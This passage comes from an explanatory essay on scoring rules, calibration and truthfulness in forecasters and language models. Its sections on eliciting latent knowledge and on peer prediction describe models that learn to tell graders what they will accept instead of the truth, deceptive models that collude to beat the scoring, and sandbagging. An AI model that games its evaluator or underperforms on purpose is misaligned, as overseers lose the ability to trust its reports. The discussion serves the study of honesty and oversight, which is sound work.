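The logarithmic loss used in pretraining is strictly proper, but it scores the model's next-token predictions against whatever the writer put next, true or false. If 70 percent of the texts containing the question "What happens when you break a mirror?" continue with "seven years of bad luck", a perfect predictor gives that continuation a probability of 0.7.

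In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called a false answer of this kind an imitative falsehood, meaning that the training objective encourages it because it is likely in the training text. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, avoided false statements on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

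We would expect a better predictor of human text to behave like this, but the way the questions were chosen could also explain the result. Lin and colleagues had discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, so the remaining ones might have been hard for another reason, such as unusual wording. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. A second family of models, which had not been used to select the questions, also got worse with size. These checks make imitation the more likely explanation for much of the effect.

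The pattern has since changed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reports that the highest scores now often come from the most capable models, and that the strongest one tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to the human level. Training after pretraining accounts for part of this change, since models without it score well below chat models of similar general ability. Lin and colleagues had predicted in 2021 that such training would help more than size alone.

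More surprisingly, larger models now seem to do better even without the further training. This is compatible with the theorem, because a perfect predictor reproduces only the errors found in texts that fit its prompt. There are two conjectures about the cause. Larger models may be better at recognising that a question comes from the kind of text where a correct answer follows, and newer training text may contain more corrections of these myths.

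The newer version of the benchmark, which offers one true and one false answer to each question, has a different labelling problem. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it classified 68.9 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Negation was the most useful clue, because the right answer to a question about a myth is often a denial. A developer who trained a model on these labels would therefore partly be rewarding it for negations, though this does not show that current models rely on the clue. Namjoo and colleagues have released a subset of 476 of the 790 pairs on which their classifier does hardly better than chance.

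A model trained only on true text would still give some false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model which fits its training text in a calibrated way must make errors about facts that follow no pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, such a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text is entirely correct. These errors come from missing information, so more examples of each fact would help, whereas more copies of a common myth would only make a perfect predictor repeat it more often.

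### Models that learn to predict the grader

Developers increasingly want to ask models questions whose answers they cannot check. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", which is how to train an AI system to report what it knows, even about facts hidden from the people asking. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and prove two discouraging theorems.

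Their agents give a single answer instead of a probability. An agent is honest if it always gives the answer it considers most probable, given what it has observed. An evaluation simulator always gives the answer the evaluator would consider right. The evaluator can be a person, another model or an automatic check. In the example with the graders, an honest agent calls the claim false because it gives the claim a probability of only 0.3. An evaluation simulator calls it true because the graders will probably accept it.

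Friedl and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model trained to classify code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer supplies the labels, and the developers hope the model will later catch bugs too subtle for the engineer to see. During training, the model could learn to predict whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would think it is. These two policies give opposite answers on code with a bug the engineer would miss.

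Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent will be dishonest and simulate the evaluator. An agent is fully capable if its answers always earn the highest expected reward. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. For example, if the engineer overlooks a certain kind of timing bug four times out of five, an agent that notices such a bug earns more, on average, by calling the code correct.

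The proof has two steps. First, the reward depends on agreement with the engineer, so a fully capable agent gives the verdict the engineer is likely to reach. Second, an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that an agent that still earns the highest reward when its environment changes must have an accurate model of that environment. Therefore, when the agent calls faulty code correct, it knows the code is faulty.

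Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect. If the engineer marked one answer in ten wrongly at random, the truth would still be the agent's best guess about the verdict, so honest answers would still earn the most reward on average. The proof also applies only to situations where the learnable mistakes occur. An agent could copy the engineer's verdicts on timing bugs, answer honestly about all other code, and still earn the highest reward in training.

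The other theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Suppose two agents both know everything relevant about the code. One reports whether the code is correct, and the other, a simulator, reports whatever the engineer will say. As long as the engineer is right, the agents give identical answers and earn identical rewards, however many examples the developers use. Asking for probabilities and scoring them with a strictly proper rule would not separate them either, because "the code is correct" and "the engineer will call it correct" are true in the same training cases. The agents give different answers only when the engineer starts to miss bugs. Friedl and colleagues conclude that a training strategy that doesn't favor one equally capable agent over another may produce the simulator.

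### What the theorems leave open

This last result depends mainly on the condition of indifference. A training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either of them. Unsurprisingly, a strategy that might produce any capable agent might produce a dishonest one. The useful part of the proof shows that perfect labels are not enough to rule out the simulator. The theorem does not give a probability that training will produce it.

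Real training methods are not indifferent, since they find some solutions much more easily than others. Honesty might be easier to learn, because predicting the engineer requires a model of the engineer's blind spots as well as the code. But pretraining has already taught the model a great deal about what people tend to write and believe, which might make predicting the engineer easier. Developers would need evidence about which effect is stronger. According to the paper's abstract, no strategy based only on an agent's behaviour can provide certainty, but the theorem also needs the indifference condition, so it would not apply to a method that used only behaviour and reliably favoured honest agents.

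Developers can also improve the labels by planting subtle bugs in the code themselves. They then know the right answer even where the engineer would miss the bug, so an agent that copies the engineer will lose reward on those examples. But the evaluator is now the engineer together with the list of planted bugs, and the theorem applies again to any kind of bug that the engineer misses and the developers didn't plant. Friedl and colleagues expect that there will always be some facts of interest that developers can't observe.

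Another possible solution is to look inside the model. If developers could find where a network represents whether the code is faulty, they could reward the model for giving answers that match that representation. Friedl and colleagues suggest this for future work. But it depends on identifying the model's belief correctly, and developers can test a method for doing so only on questions whose answers they know, so they would have to trust it on the rest.

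Both theorems also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so that every question has a clear meaning for both. This simplification favours the developers. A very advanced system might have no concept that exactly matches the one in the question, and it would then be unclear what an honest answer is.

Friedl and colleagues see two differences between their problem and the one that scoring rules solve. First, a scoring rule takes what a forecaster wants as given and rewards an honest report in the situation at hand, whereas training is supposed to shape what the agent wants, so that it answers honestly later, when a user asks and no reward is offered. Second, scoring rules apply to a full set of probabilities, but these agents name only the most probable value. Friedl and colleagues cite Claudio Heinrich's proof that no scoring rule can elicit the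 most probable value. That obstacle arises for continuous quantities such as temperature. When a question has a limited number of possible answers, a score of 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other makes the most probable answer the best one to give, provided the recorded answer is correct.

### Scoring answers against other models' answers

If no reliable label exists, a developer can still compare a model's answer with other models' answers. Economists developed this idea, called peer prediction, for surveys and product reviews. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, ICLR 2026) adapts it to language models.

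Several models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely each answer is, first without any help and then after reading the answer of one of the other models. The model whose answer the expert has read receives

ln(probability with the answer) − ln(probability without it)

The model gains about 0.92 if reading the answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, and loses about 0.69 if reading it lowers the estimate from 0.2 to 0.1. The developer can also reward the expert with the logarithmic scoring rule. This time no one can dispute the record, because everyone can see what the other model wrote.

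Honest answers score well because distorting an answer cannot add to the information it carries about the other answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models and experts have the same expectations about how answers are related, honesty by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can gain by being the only one to deceive. No other equilibrium gives a higher score, but another may give the same score. Liu and Chen point out that if everyone consistently swapped "true" and "false", the reports would predict one another just as well, and it would take at least one piece of outside information to tell the two cases apart.

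Models trained on different data will not share all their expectations. In a further theorem, Qiu and colleagues show that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if participants and experts are drawn from the same population, there are enough of both, and their disagreements are bounded. Even for a question with four possible answers and fairly mild bounds that add up to 2 on the logarithmic scale, guaranteeing with 95 percent certainty that deception gains at most 0.1 takes about 1,500 participants and as many experts. The main experiments used four participants and usually one expert, so the theorem can't be used to support their results.

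Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over those with low ones, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert was a model with only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth the size of the model being trained. Rewards from a 7-billion-parameter judge that simply graded each answer worked less well.

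Weak experts were also better at exposing deception. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times larger than a judge, the judge's grades were worse than guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones, but peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert cannot solve the problem alone and has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and gets a lower score. They found the same trend with a model that ordinary training on human feedback had made misleading, without any instruction to deceive.

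The method is much less reliable as a measure of whether an answer is right. The table shows each kind of score's correlation with correctness for participant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Zero means no relationship, and a negative value means that wrong answers tended to score higher.

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Grading by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
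| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues note that such correlations are always low when one of the two quantities can only be right or wrong, but this does not explain the negative values. They recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers. A developer who does this has to assume that the expert who does best on those questions is also good on the questions nobody can check.

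Collusion is another weakness, because the equilibrium theorems cover only one model deviating at a time. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

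Even without collusion, peer prediction rewards a model for reporting its own view, and that view may be wrong. If all the models have learned the same myth from the same texts, repeating the myth helps the expert predict what the others will say. This might be one reason why the correlation between a subject's average score and its average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

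## Forecasts that are calibrated but carry little information

Even if the labels are correct, the forecasts do not affect the events, and the forecaster reports honestly, the forecaster may still know almost nothing. In a town where it rains on 10 percent of days, anyone who has looked up that figure can forecast 0.1 every evening. These forecasts are honest and, in the long run, perfectly calibrated, but they do not indicate which days will be wet.

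### Murphy's split of the Brier loss

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate a lack of information from poor calibration. Group the forecasts by their stated probability. In the group with report r, let c be the share of events that happened. The group's average Brier loss is

c(1 − r)² + (1 − c)r² = (r − c)² + c(1 − c)

This is the algebra behind the misreporting cost, with the observed share c in place of the belief p. Now average over all the forecasts. The average of c is the base rate b, the overall share of events that happened, and the average of c² is b² plus the average of (c − b)². The total loss is therefore

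average of (r − c)² − average of (c − b)² + b(1 − b)

The average of (r − c)² is the calibration error, which is zero for perfectly calibrated forecasts. The ECE averages the same gaps without squaring them. The average of (c − b)² is the resolution, which measures how far the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. The remaining term, b(1 − b), is the event's uncertainty, which is the same for every forecaster. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends this decomposition to every strictly proper score.

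In the dry town, b is 0.1 and the uncertainty is 0.09. Suppose a second forecaster has a radar and reports 0.4 on a fifth of days and 0.025 on the rest. It rains on 40 percent of the days with the higher forecast and 2.5 percent of the others, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated too.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
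| Always 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 or 0.025 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |

Always forecasting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25. The improvement to 0.09 comes entirely from knowing that the town is dry, not from knowing anything about a particular day.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that the split is useful only when several forecasts share a value. If every forecast is different, each group contains one event, c is always 0 or 1, and the calibration error equals the entire loss. Analysts can avoid this by grouping similar forecasts, but the split is then approximate.

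### How many questions it takes to see the difference

The radar forecaster's average lead over the constant forecast is 0.0225, but daily leads vary much more. After a report of 0.4, the lead is 0.45 if it rains and −0.15 if it does not. After a report of 0.025, the corresponding leads are about −0.14 and 0.01. The standard deviation of the daily leads is about 0.137, so the standard error of their average over n independent days is 0.137/√n. The expected lead reaches two standard errors after about 150 days, only 15 of which are likely to be wet.

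Even then, the measured lead will fall short of two standard errors in about half of all such tests, and with 300 days it will do so in about one in five. Real questions are often not independent either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that forecasts American politics in 2025 from the vantage point of September 2024. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election, so a hundred such questions provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones.

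### Comparison with a base rate

A skill score makes the lack of information easier to see. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's loss to the loss of a reference forecast. With the constant forecast of 0.1 as the reference, the radar forecaster has a skill of 0.25 and the constant forecaster has a skill of 0. If the reference were a constant forecast of 0.5, the constant forecaster would have a skill of 0.64.

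A good reference forecast matters most when the event is very common or very rare. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) models how new words spread and forecasts an event that happens 90.2 percent of the time, so a constant forecast has a loss of only 0.088. The study therefore reports skill, which fell from 0.24 to 0.13 when the model's assumptions did not match the data.

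Comparison with the base rate can also show that a seemingly respectable score is poor. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reports how well language models predicted whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. DeepSeek's loss was 0.223, better than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5 but worse than the base-rate forecast's 0.193. The model had useful information, but it answered exactly 0 or 100 percent for 85 percent of the trials. Correcting its probabilities afterwards lowered the loss to 0.148. Correction could not achieve this with a constant forecast, which has no information to distinguish one trial from another.

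A single base rate is too weak a reference when a test mixes different kinds of question. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 questions on events that happen half the time and 50 on events that happen 5 percent of the time. The overall base rate is 27.5 percent, and always forecasting it gives a loss of 0.199. A forecaster who only recognizes which kind of question it is, and reports 0.5 or 0.05, has a loss of 0.149. This forecaster has a skill of 0.25, the same as the radar forecaster's, but has no information that distinguishes questions of the same kind.

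The average loss on such a test also rewards knowledge about the even-odds questions more than knowledge about the rare events. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the even-odds questions has a loss of 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but lowers the loss on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15 has a loss of about 0.1. Reporting skill separately for each kind of question avoids this problem.

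Skill scores are generally improper, so a developer who wants training to reward improvement over a base rate should subtract the reference forecast's loss instead of dividing by it.

### Proper scores do reward information

Proper scoring rules do give the radar forecaster the better score. More generally, if one forecaster knows everything that another knows and more, and both report honestly, the better-informed one never has a worse expected score on the same questions. This is an advantage over measures of calibration alone, which can favour the less informed forecaster.

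Paleka and colleagues show how a calibrated forecast can carry little information, using a conclave in which 100 cardinals could become pope. One forecaster gives each cardinal a probability of 1 percent, which is perfectly calibrated because exactly one of them wins. Another gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5 percent to each of the others. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because 20 percent of the front-runners win rather than 10 percent, but has a lower (better) average Brier loss, about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

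A score alone does not show how much the forecaster could have known. Suppose it rains on 10 percent of days in each of two towns. In the first, rain is as unpredictable as the roll of a ten-sided die, while in the second a barometer shows without error whether it will rain the next day. Always forecasting 0.1 gives an average Brier loss of 0.09 in both towns. Nobody can do better in the first town, but in the second a forecaster who used the barometer could reduce the loss to zero.

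*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits a forecaster's loss by comparing the forecaster with an ideal one who makes the best use of all the available data. In the paper's example, half the cases have a probability of 0.9 and half have a probability of 0.1, and the data show which is which. A constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has a loss of 0.25. Of this, 0.16 comes from ignoring the data and 0.09 from uncertainty that remains even with the data. An evaluator can't estimate these two parts from the constant forecasts and the outcomes alone, and also needs a good model of what the data imply. The 0.09 is irreducible only relative to the available data, and better measurements might reduce it.

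Strict propriety does not help detect ignorance, because a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes, however little it knows. A poor score could come from ignorance or from sandbagging, in which the forecaster deliberately performs worse than it could.

### Calibration that transfers without knowledge

A language model's forecasts can be calibrated without being informative, or the reverse. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests models on biological hypotheses from three fields: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. A model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and then states the probability that the hypothesis is true. Half the hypotheses are true, so a constant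 forecast of 0.5 is calibrated, and its squared-error loss is 0.25.

GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave the true hypothesis a higher probability than the false one in about three quarters of pairs. But their Brier losses were not significantly better than 0.25, mainly because their probabilities were too low. The researchers then trained versions of the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B with strictly proper scores. The best version had a loss of 0.177 and ordered 82 percent of pairs correctly.

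When they trained this version on two of the fields and tested it on the third, they found the opposite problem. Its calibration carried over to the new field, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. By Brier score, it kept 70 percent of the fully trained model's performance in the drug experiments and only 26 percent in human genetics. A developer who checked only calibration in the new field could easily conclude that the training had generalized.

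### The information gap and the reporting gap

A forecaster that looks for its own evidence can miss relevant facts or draw the wrong conclusion from those it finds. Ye and colleagues separate these failures in their analysis of AlphaBet, a method that trains a model to search a news archive and then forecast. They compare three forecasts: the best one possible from everything in the archive up to the forecast date, the best one possible from what the model has found, and the one the model reports. The information gap is the difference in expected score between the first two, and the reporting gap is the difference between the last two.

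Suppose the archive contains an article that, once read, would justify a forecast of either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability. The model misses the article. The evidence it did find justifies 0.6, but it reports 0.7. Under the Brier rule, missing the article adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the model's expected loss (the information gap), and reporting 0.7 instead of 0.6 adds 0.1² = 0.01 (the reporting gap). A perfect reader of the whole archive would have an expected loss of 0.15, so the model's is 0.15 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.25.

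Ye and colleagues prove that maximizing a strictly proper score is the same as minimizing the sum of the two gaps, provided no information about the outcome leaks in from outside the archive. Training can therefore reward better searching as well as better reporting, but the sum can shrink while one gap grows.

GLM-4.5-Air was trained on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, using the Brier reward without GRPO's distorting division. The model forecast most events on several dates before the outcome was known, and each forecast received its own reward. The table shows the Brier loss, which ranges from 0 to 2, for two sets of later events. The uniform forecast gives every possible answer the same probability.

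| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform forecast | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| GLM-4.5-Air after AlphaBet | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.624 | 0.497 |

AlphaBet lowered the model's loss by about 14 percent on both Forecast-Dojo and FutureX. Before training, the model's loss on Forecast-Dojo was only 5 percent below that of a uniform forecast, which gives every listed answer the same probability. After training, it was 19 percent below. On FutureX, the gap grew from 10 to 22 percent. These gains are substantial, but most of the uniform forecast's loss remains, and the scores do not show how much of it any forecaster could have avoided.

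The uniform forecast is also a weak reference, since it ignores even how often similar events have happened. The crowd's forecast on the same date is a stronger one. Ye and colleagues compared it with the models' forecasts on Forecast-Dojo, using the logarithmic score. On average, the crowd gave the actual outcome about twice the probability that the untrained model did, and about one and a half times the probability that the trained model did. The crowd may have had information that was not in the archive, but its lead suggests that better forecasts were possible.

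To find out which gap had shrunk, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the model found before and after training. They gave each collection to several models that could read but not search. The table shows these models' losses on Forecast-Dojo.

| Reader | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
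| GLM-4.5-Air after AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

The articles found after training helped every reader, including models from other companies, so the search had improved. But they lowered the loss by only 0.011 to 0.016, while replacing the untrained reader with the trained one lowered it by about 0.06. Roughly four fifths of the improvement therefore came from better use of the evidence and better reporting. Even without articles, the trained reader kept more than half of its advantage, and the untrained model did worse than the uniform forecast.

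The experiment can measure how much the gaps changed but not how large they still are, because nobody knows the best possible forecast from the archive. GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly better than the trained model when both had the same articles. The trained model may still have a reporting gap, or GPT-5.6 Terra may have had more information to begin with, since it also did better when neither had articles.

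### Rewarding the effort of finding evidence

Looking for evidence takes time or computing power, so, as with the experiments of McCarthy's weatherman, it is worthwhile only if the gain in expected reward outweighs the resources used. In the dry town, the radar adds only 0.0225 per forecast. If using it takes more than that gain is worth, the forecaster does best to ignore it and honestly report 0.1. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) explains that any proper rule can elicit a prediction the forecaster has already formed, but not every rule motivates the forecaster to gather information first when doing so takes effort.

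AlphaBet's reward did not penalize searching. The trained model's loss was about 0.137 lower when it read the articles it had found than when it read none. If a developer deducted more than that from the reward for the searches behind each forecast, the model would get a higher reward by answering from the question alone.

A developer could scale up all the rewards to make searching worthwhile, but someone who pays human forecasters has a limited budget. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) therefore limit every payment to between 0 and 1 and look for the proper rule that gives the largest gain from effort. If G is the convex function that defines the rule, this gain is the average of G over the beliefs that the evidence might produce, minus G at the starting belief. The best G is V-shaped, with its tip at the starting belief, which a forecaster who makes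 no effort keeps.

*Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) describes this rule as a choice between two bets. In the dry town, one bet pays 1 if it rains and the other pays 1/9 if it stays dry. Without the radar, either bet pays 0.1 on average. With the radar, the forecaster chooses the rain bet when the chance of rain is 0.4 and the dry bet when it is 0.025. This raises the average payoff to about 0.167, a gain of 0.067, which is about three times the gain under the Brier rule.

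The difference is larger for weak evidence. If a clue moves a belief from 0.5 to either 0.49 or 0.51, the expected Brier reward rises by 0.0001, the square of the change. With a starting belief of 0.5, the V-shaped rule gives a reward of 1 for a correct bet, so the same clue raises the expected reward by 0.01, a hundred times as much.

The drawback of the V-shaped rule, as with risk-averse forecasters, is that reports reveal only whether the new belief is above or below the old one. Li and colleagues point out that adding a little of a strictly proper rule makes the honest report the unique best one. If a tenth of the payment in the dry town follows the Brier rule, the gain from the radar is still 0.062. But the incentive for an exact report is weak, because reporting 0.3 instead of 0.4 lowers the expected payment by only 0.001.

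The designer also has to know the forecaster's starting belief. If the designer does not know it, the Brier rule is a reasonable choice. Li and colleagues prove that its incentive for effort is within a constant factor of the best that any single rule can guarantee across different starting beliefs.

Risk aversion can raise or lower the value of effort. Liu and Saona consider a forecaster who starts at 0.5 and can buy a signal that moves the belief to 0.75 or 0.25. If a correct bet pays 1, a risk-neutral forecaster will pay up to 0.25 for the signal. A moderately risk-averse one will pay slightly more, about 0.263, but an extremely risk-averse one will pay almost nothing.

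Averaging scores over many questions can weaken a forecaster's incentive to make an effort. Suppose a test has 100 even-odds questions, and a search has a 1 percent chance of revealing the answer to each one, independently of the others. If a correct bet earns 1 point, a wrong bet earns 0, and the developer averages the points, searching raises the expected score by only 0.005. Li and colleagues suggest letting the forecaster choose which question counts. The search has a 63 percent chance of revealing at least one answer, so under this rule it raises the expected score by about 0.32. The forecaster then has a strong reason to search, but no reason to report honestly on the other 99 questions.

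## Forecasters who sincerely believe something false

Self-deception here means believing something because it is useful or pleasant to believe, rather than because the evidence supports it, and then reporting that belief honestly. Even a forecaster with good evidence may do this. Self-deception therefore differs from ignorance, since a forecaster who knows little may still believe only what the evidence supports.

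Suppose a job applicant thinks they are equally likely to pass or fail an aptitude test, then gets two independent clues about the result. Each clue is right 80 percent of the time. One suggests a pass and the other a fail, so the probability of a pass stays at 0.5. If the applicant finds an excuse to dismiss the bad news, the remaining clue raises their belief in a pass to 0.8.

Under the Brier rule, this applicant reports 0.8, as the theorem predicts. But only half of the applicants with such mixed clues pass, so reports of 0.8 score −0.34 on average, while reports of 0.5 would score −0.25. The applicant introduced the distortion before reporting, when weighing the evidence.

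An applicant who believed 0.5 but said 0.8 to impress an employer would get the same scores as one who had deceived themselves into believing 0.8. A larger payment for accuracy would give both a stronger reason to report what they believe, which is 0.5 for the bluffer and 0.8 for the self-deceived applicant. A larger payment reduces self-deception only if it makes people weigh the evidence more carefully when forming their beliefs.

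### A small loss on a few questions

Suppose a forecaster's beliefs fit the evidence except on questions about itself, which make up a tenth of the total. On those questions, its probabilities are 0.3 too high. This error adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the expected Brier loss on each of them, and 0.009 to the average over all questions. If the average loss would otherwise be 0.15, it is now 0.159.

An evaluator could easily miss this. Suppose that on questions about itself, the forecaster reports 0.8 for events that have a probability of 0.5. Even if the evaluator compared it with an unbiased but otherwise identical forecaster, the expected difference in average loss over all questions would reach two standard errors only after about 480 questions. If the evaluator looked only at questions about the forecaster, the gap between the reported 80 percent and the observed 50 percent would reach two standard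 errors after about 11. But the evaluator would have to suspect those questions in particular, and the gap would not show whether the forecaster believes its own reports.

Repeated scoring often corrects false beliefs when scores are frequent and prompt, as they are for a weather forecaster. A false belief can survive if outcomes are rare, arrive years later or are never scored. For example, an AI agent that overrates its chances of finishing year-long projects would get very few corrections.

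The bias can also persist under frequent scoring if the belief brings some other reward, perhaps because employers hire confident people. The arithmetic is the same as for a forecaster who knowingly exaggerates to earn a bonus. If the bonus is 0.6 times the forecaster's confidence, added to an ordinary Brier reward, total reward is highest with a bias of 0.3, as in the example, and training that selected for total reward would preserve that bias.

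### People who expect to persuade others

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, since confidence is hard to fake. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this on 288 people in Munich, who took an intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. Half then learned they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers, face to face, that they had done well. Before any interviews, everyone privately stated the probability that they were in the top two of their group.

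Accurate answers gave the best chance of a €3 prize. After a participant stated r, the computer drew a probability q at random. If q was above r, the participant won with probability q, and otherwise they won if they really were in the top two. If every q from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance of winning is

(1 + y − (y − r)²)/2

where y is 1 for someone in the top two and 0 for anyone else. This is half the Brier reward plus an amount that the report cannot change, so the payment is strictly proper.

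The average estimate should have been 50 percent, since half of each group is in the top two. People who expected to persuade someone gave 62.0 percent on average, and the others gave 57.8 percent. This difference is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant if one unusually pessimistic member of the comparison group is excluded. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8 versus 54.4 percent.

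Candidates' confidence also raised the interviewers' estimates of them. Before the interviews, each candidate got a hint about their result that was right three times out of four, so some people gained or lost confidence by chance. Each extra percentage point of confidence raised the interviewers' estimate by about 0.3 points, although the margin of error is wide.

The payment for accuracy was a very weak incentive by comparison. For someone with a true chance of 50 percent, raising the report from 57.8 to 62.0 percent lowers the expected payment by about one cent, so some participants might have knowingly overstated their confidence. Schwardmann and van der Weele looked for evidence that a wish to appear consistent explained the result and found none, but a stricter test would raise the payment for accuracy.

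### Debaters who persuade themselves

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) ran such a test with 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions. The organizers assigned each debater at random to argue for or against a motion and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the researchers asked the debaters how likely it was that statements that would help one side were true, such as that more than 35 percent of British respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. They also asked how likely the side in favour of the motion was to win most of the parallel debates in other rooms.

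A report of r won a prize with probability 1 − (y − r)², the same strictly proper rule that Danz and colleagues used in their urn experiment. Showing people these payments can pull their reports towards 50 percent, but that would shrink a gap between the two sides rather than create one. Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups did not differ in their beliefs about the facts. The table shows how many percentage points apart they were later, with each side's beliefs favouring its own position.

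| Question | Before the debate | After the debate | Before, €5 prize | Before, €50 prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 7.2 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Results in other rooms | 5.9 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

The researchers varied the prize only at the two online competitions, where they also collected all the answers about other rooms after the debate. Neither difference between the prizes is statistically significant. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour did not clearly narrow the gaps either.

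Making the prize ten times larger added only a small incentive to be accurate. If each side's beliefs about the facts move by four percentage points in its own favour, the chance of winning falls by 0.04², or 0.16 percentage points, which is worth 8 cents with the €50 prize. The result is good evidence that people deceive themselves when accuracy matters a little to them, but much weaker evidence about what they would do if it mattered a lot.

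Schwardmann and colleagues estimate a larger loss by comparing the debaters with the competition's judges, who had no side to argue. The judges had a 69.3 percent chance of winning, against about 65.5 percent for the debaters. Self-persuasion would have to move beliefs by about 19 points to explain this difference by itself, so most of the difference probably has another cause, such as the judges' greater knowledge. Even the judges would have done better by always answering 50 percent, which wins 75 percent of the time.

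There are good reasons to think the debaters' beliefs changed, not just their reports. Their answers did not affect the debate. The next day, after they had argued other motions, the gap in beliefs about the facts was still about 80 percent of its size just after the debate.

Part of the distortion came from the choice of evidence. While preparing, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14 percent of the gap on facts and 44 percent of the gap on results in other rooms. Similarly, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that when people who expected to persuade others of their ability could look for information about their own performance, they searched in ways likely to bring good news.

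Debaters with more years of practice had a smaller gap on facts, about 4 points compared with 10 for the rest, but experience made no clear difference to beliefs about other rooms. This is a weak test of repeated scoring, because competitions score debaters on persuasion, not on the accuracy of their beliefs. People can also distort the feedback they receive. Schwardmann and colleagues cite a study of managers who misremembered their past performance reviews in ways that kept them overconfident.

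### A false belief that buys accuracy elsewhere

Holding a false belief can even make a forecaster more accurate overall. In a 2013 example by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse. If Emily has credence q that the first child is there, each of the other ten will independently come out to play with probability 1 − q/2.

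If Emily believes what she sees, so that q = 1, each of the ten other children has an even chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is then 0.5, and her total Brier loss is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she persuades herself that the first child is not there, she loses 1 on that belief, but all ten others will certainly come out and she can predict this perfectly, so her total loss is only 1. As with performative forecasts, she gains by making events more predictable, but here her belief has this effect even if she never reports it.

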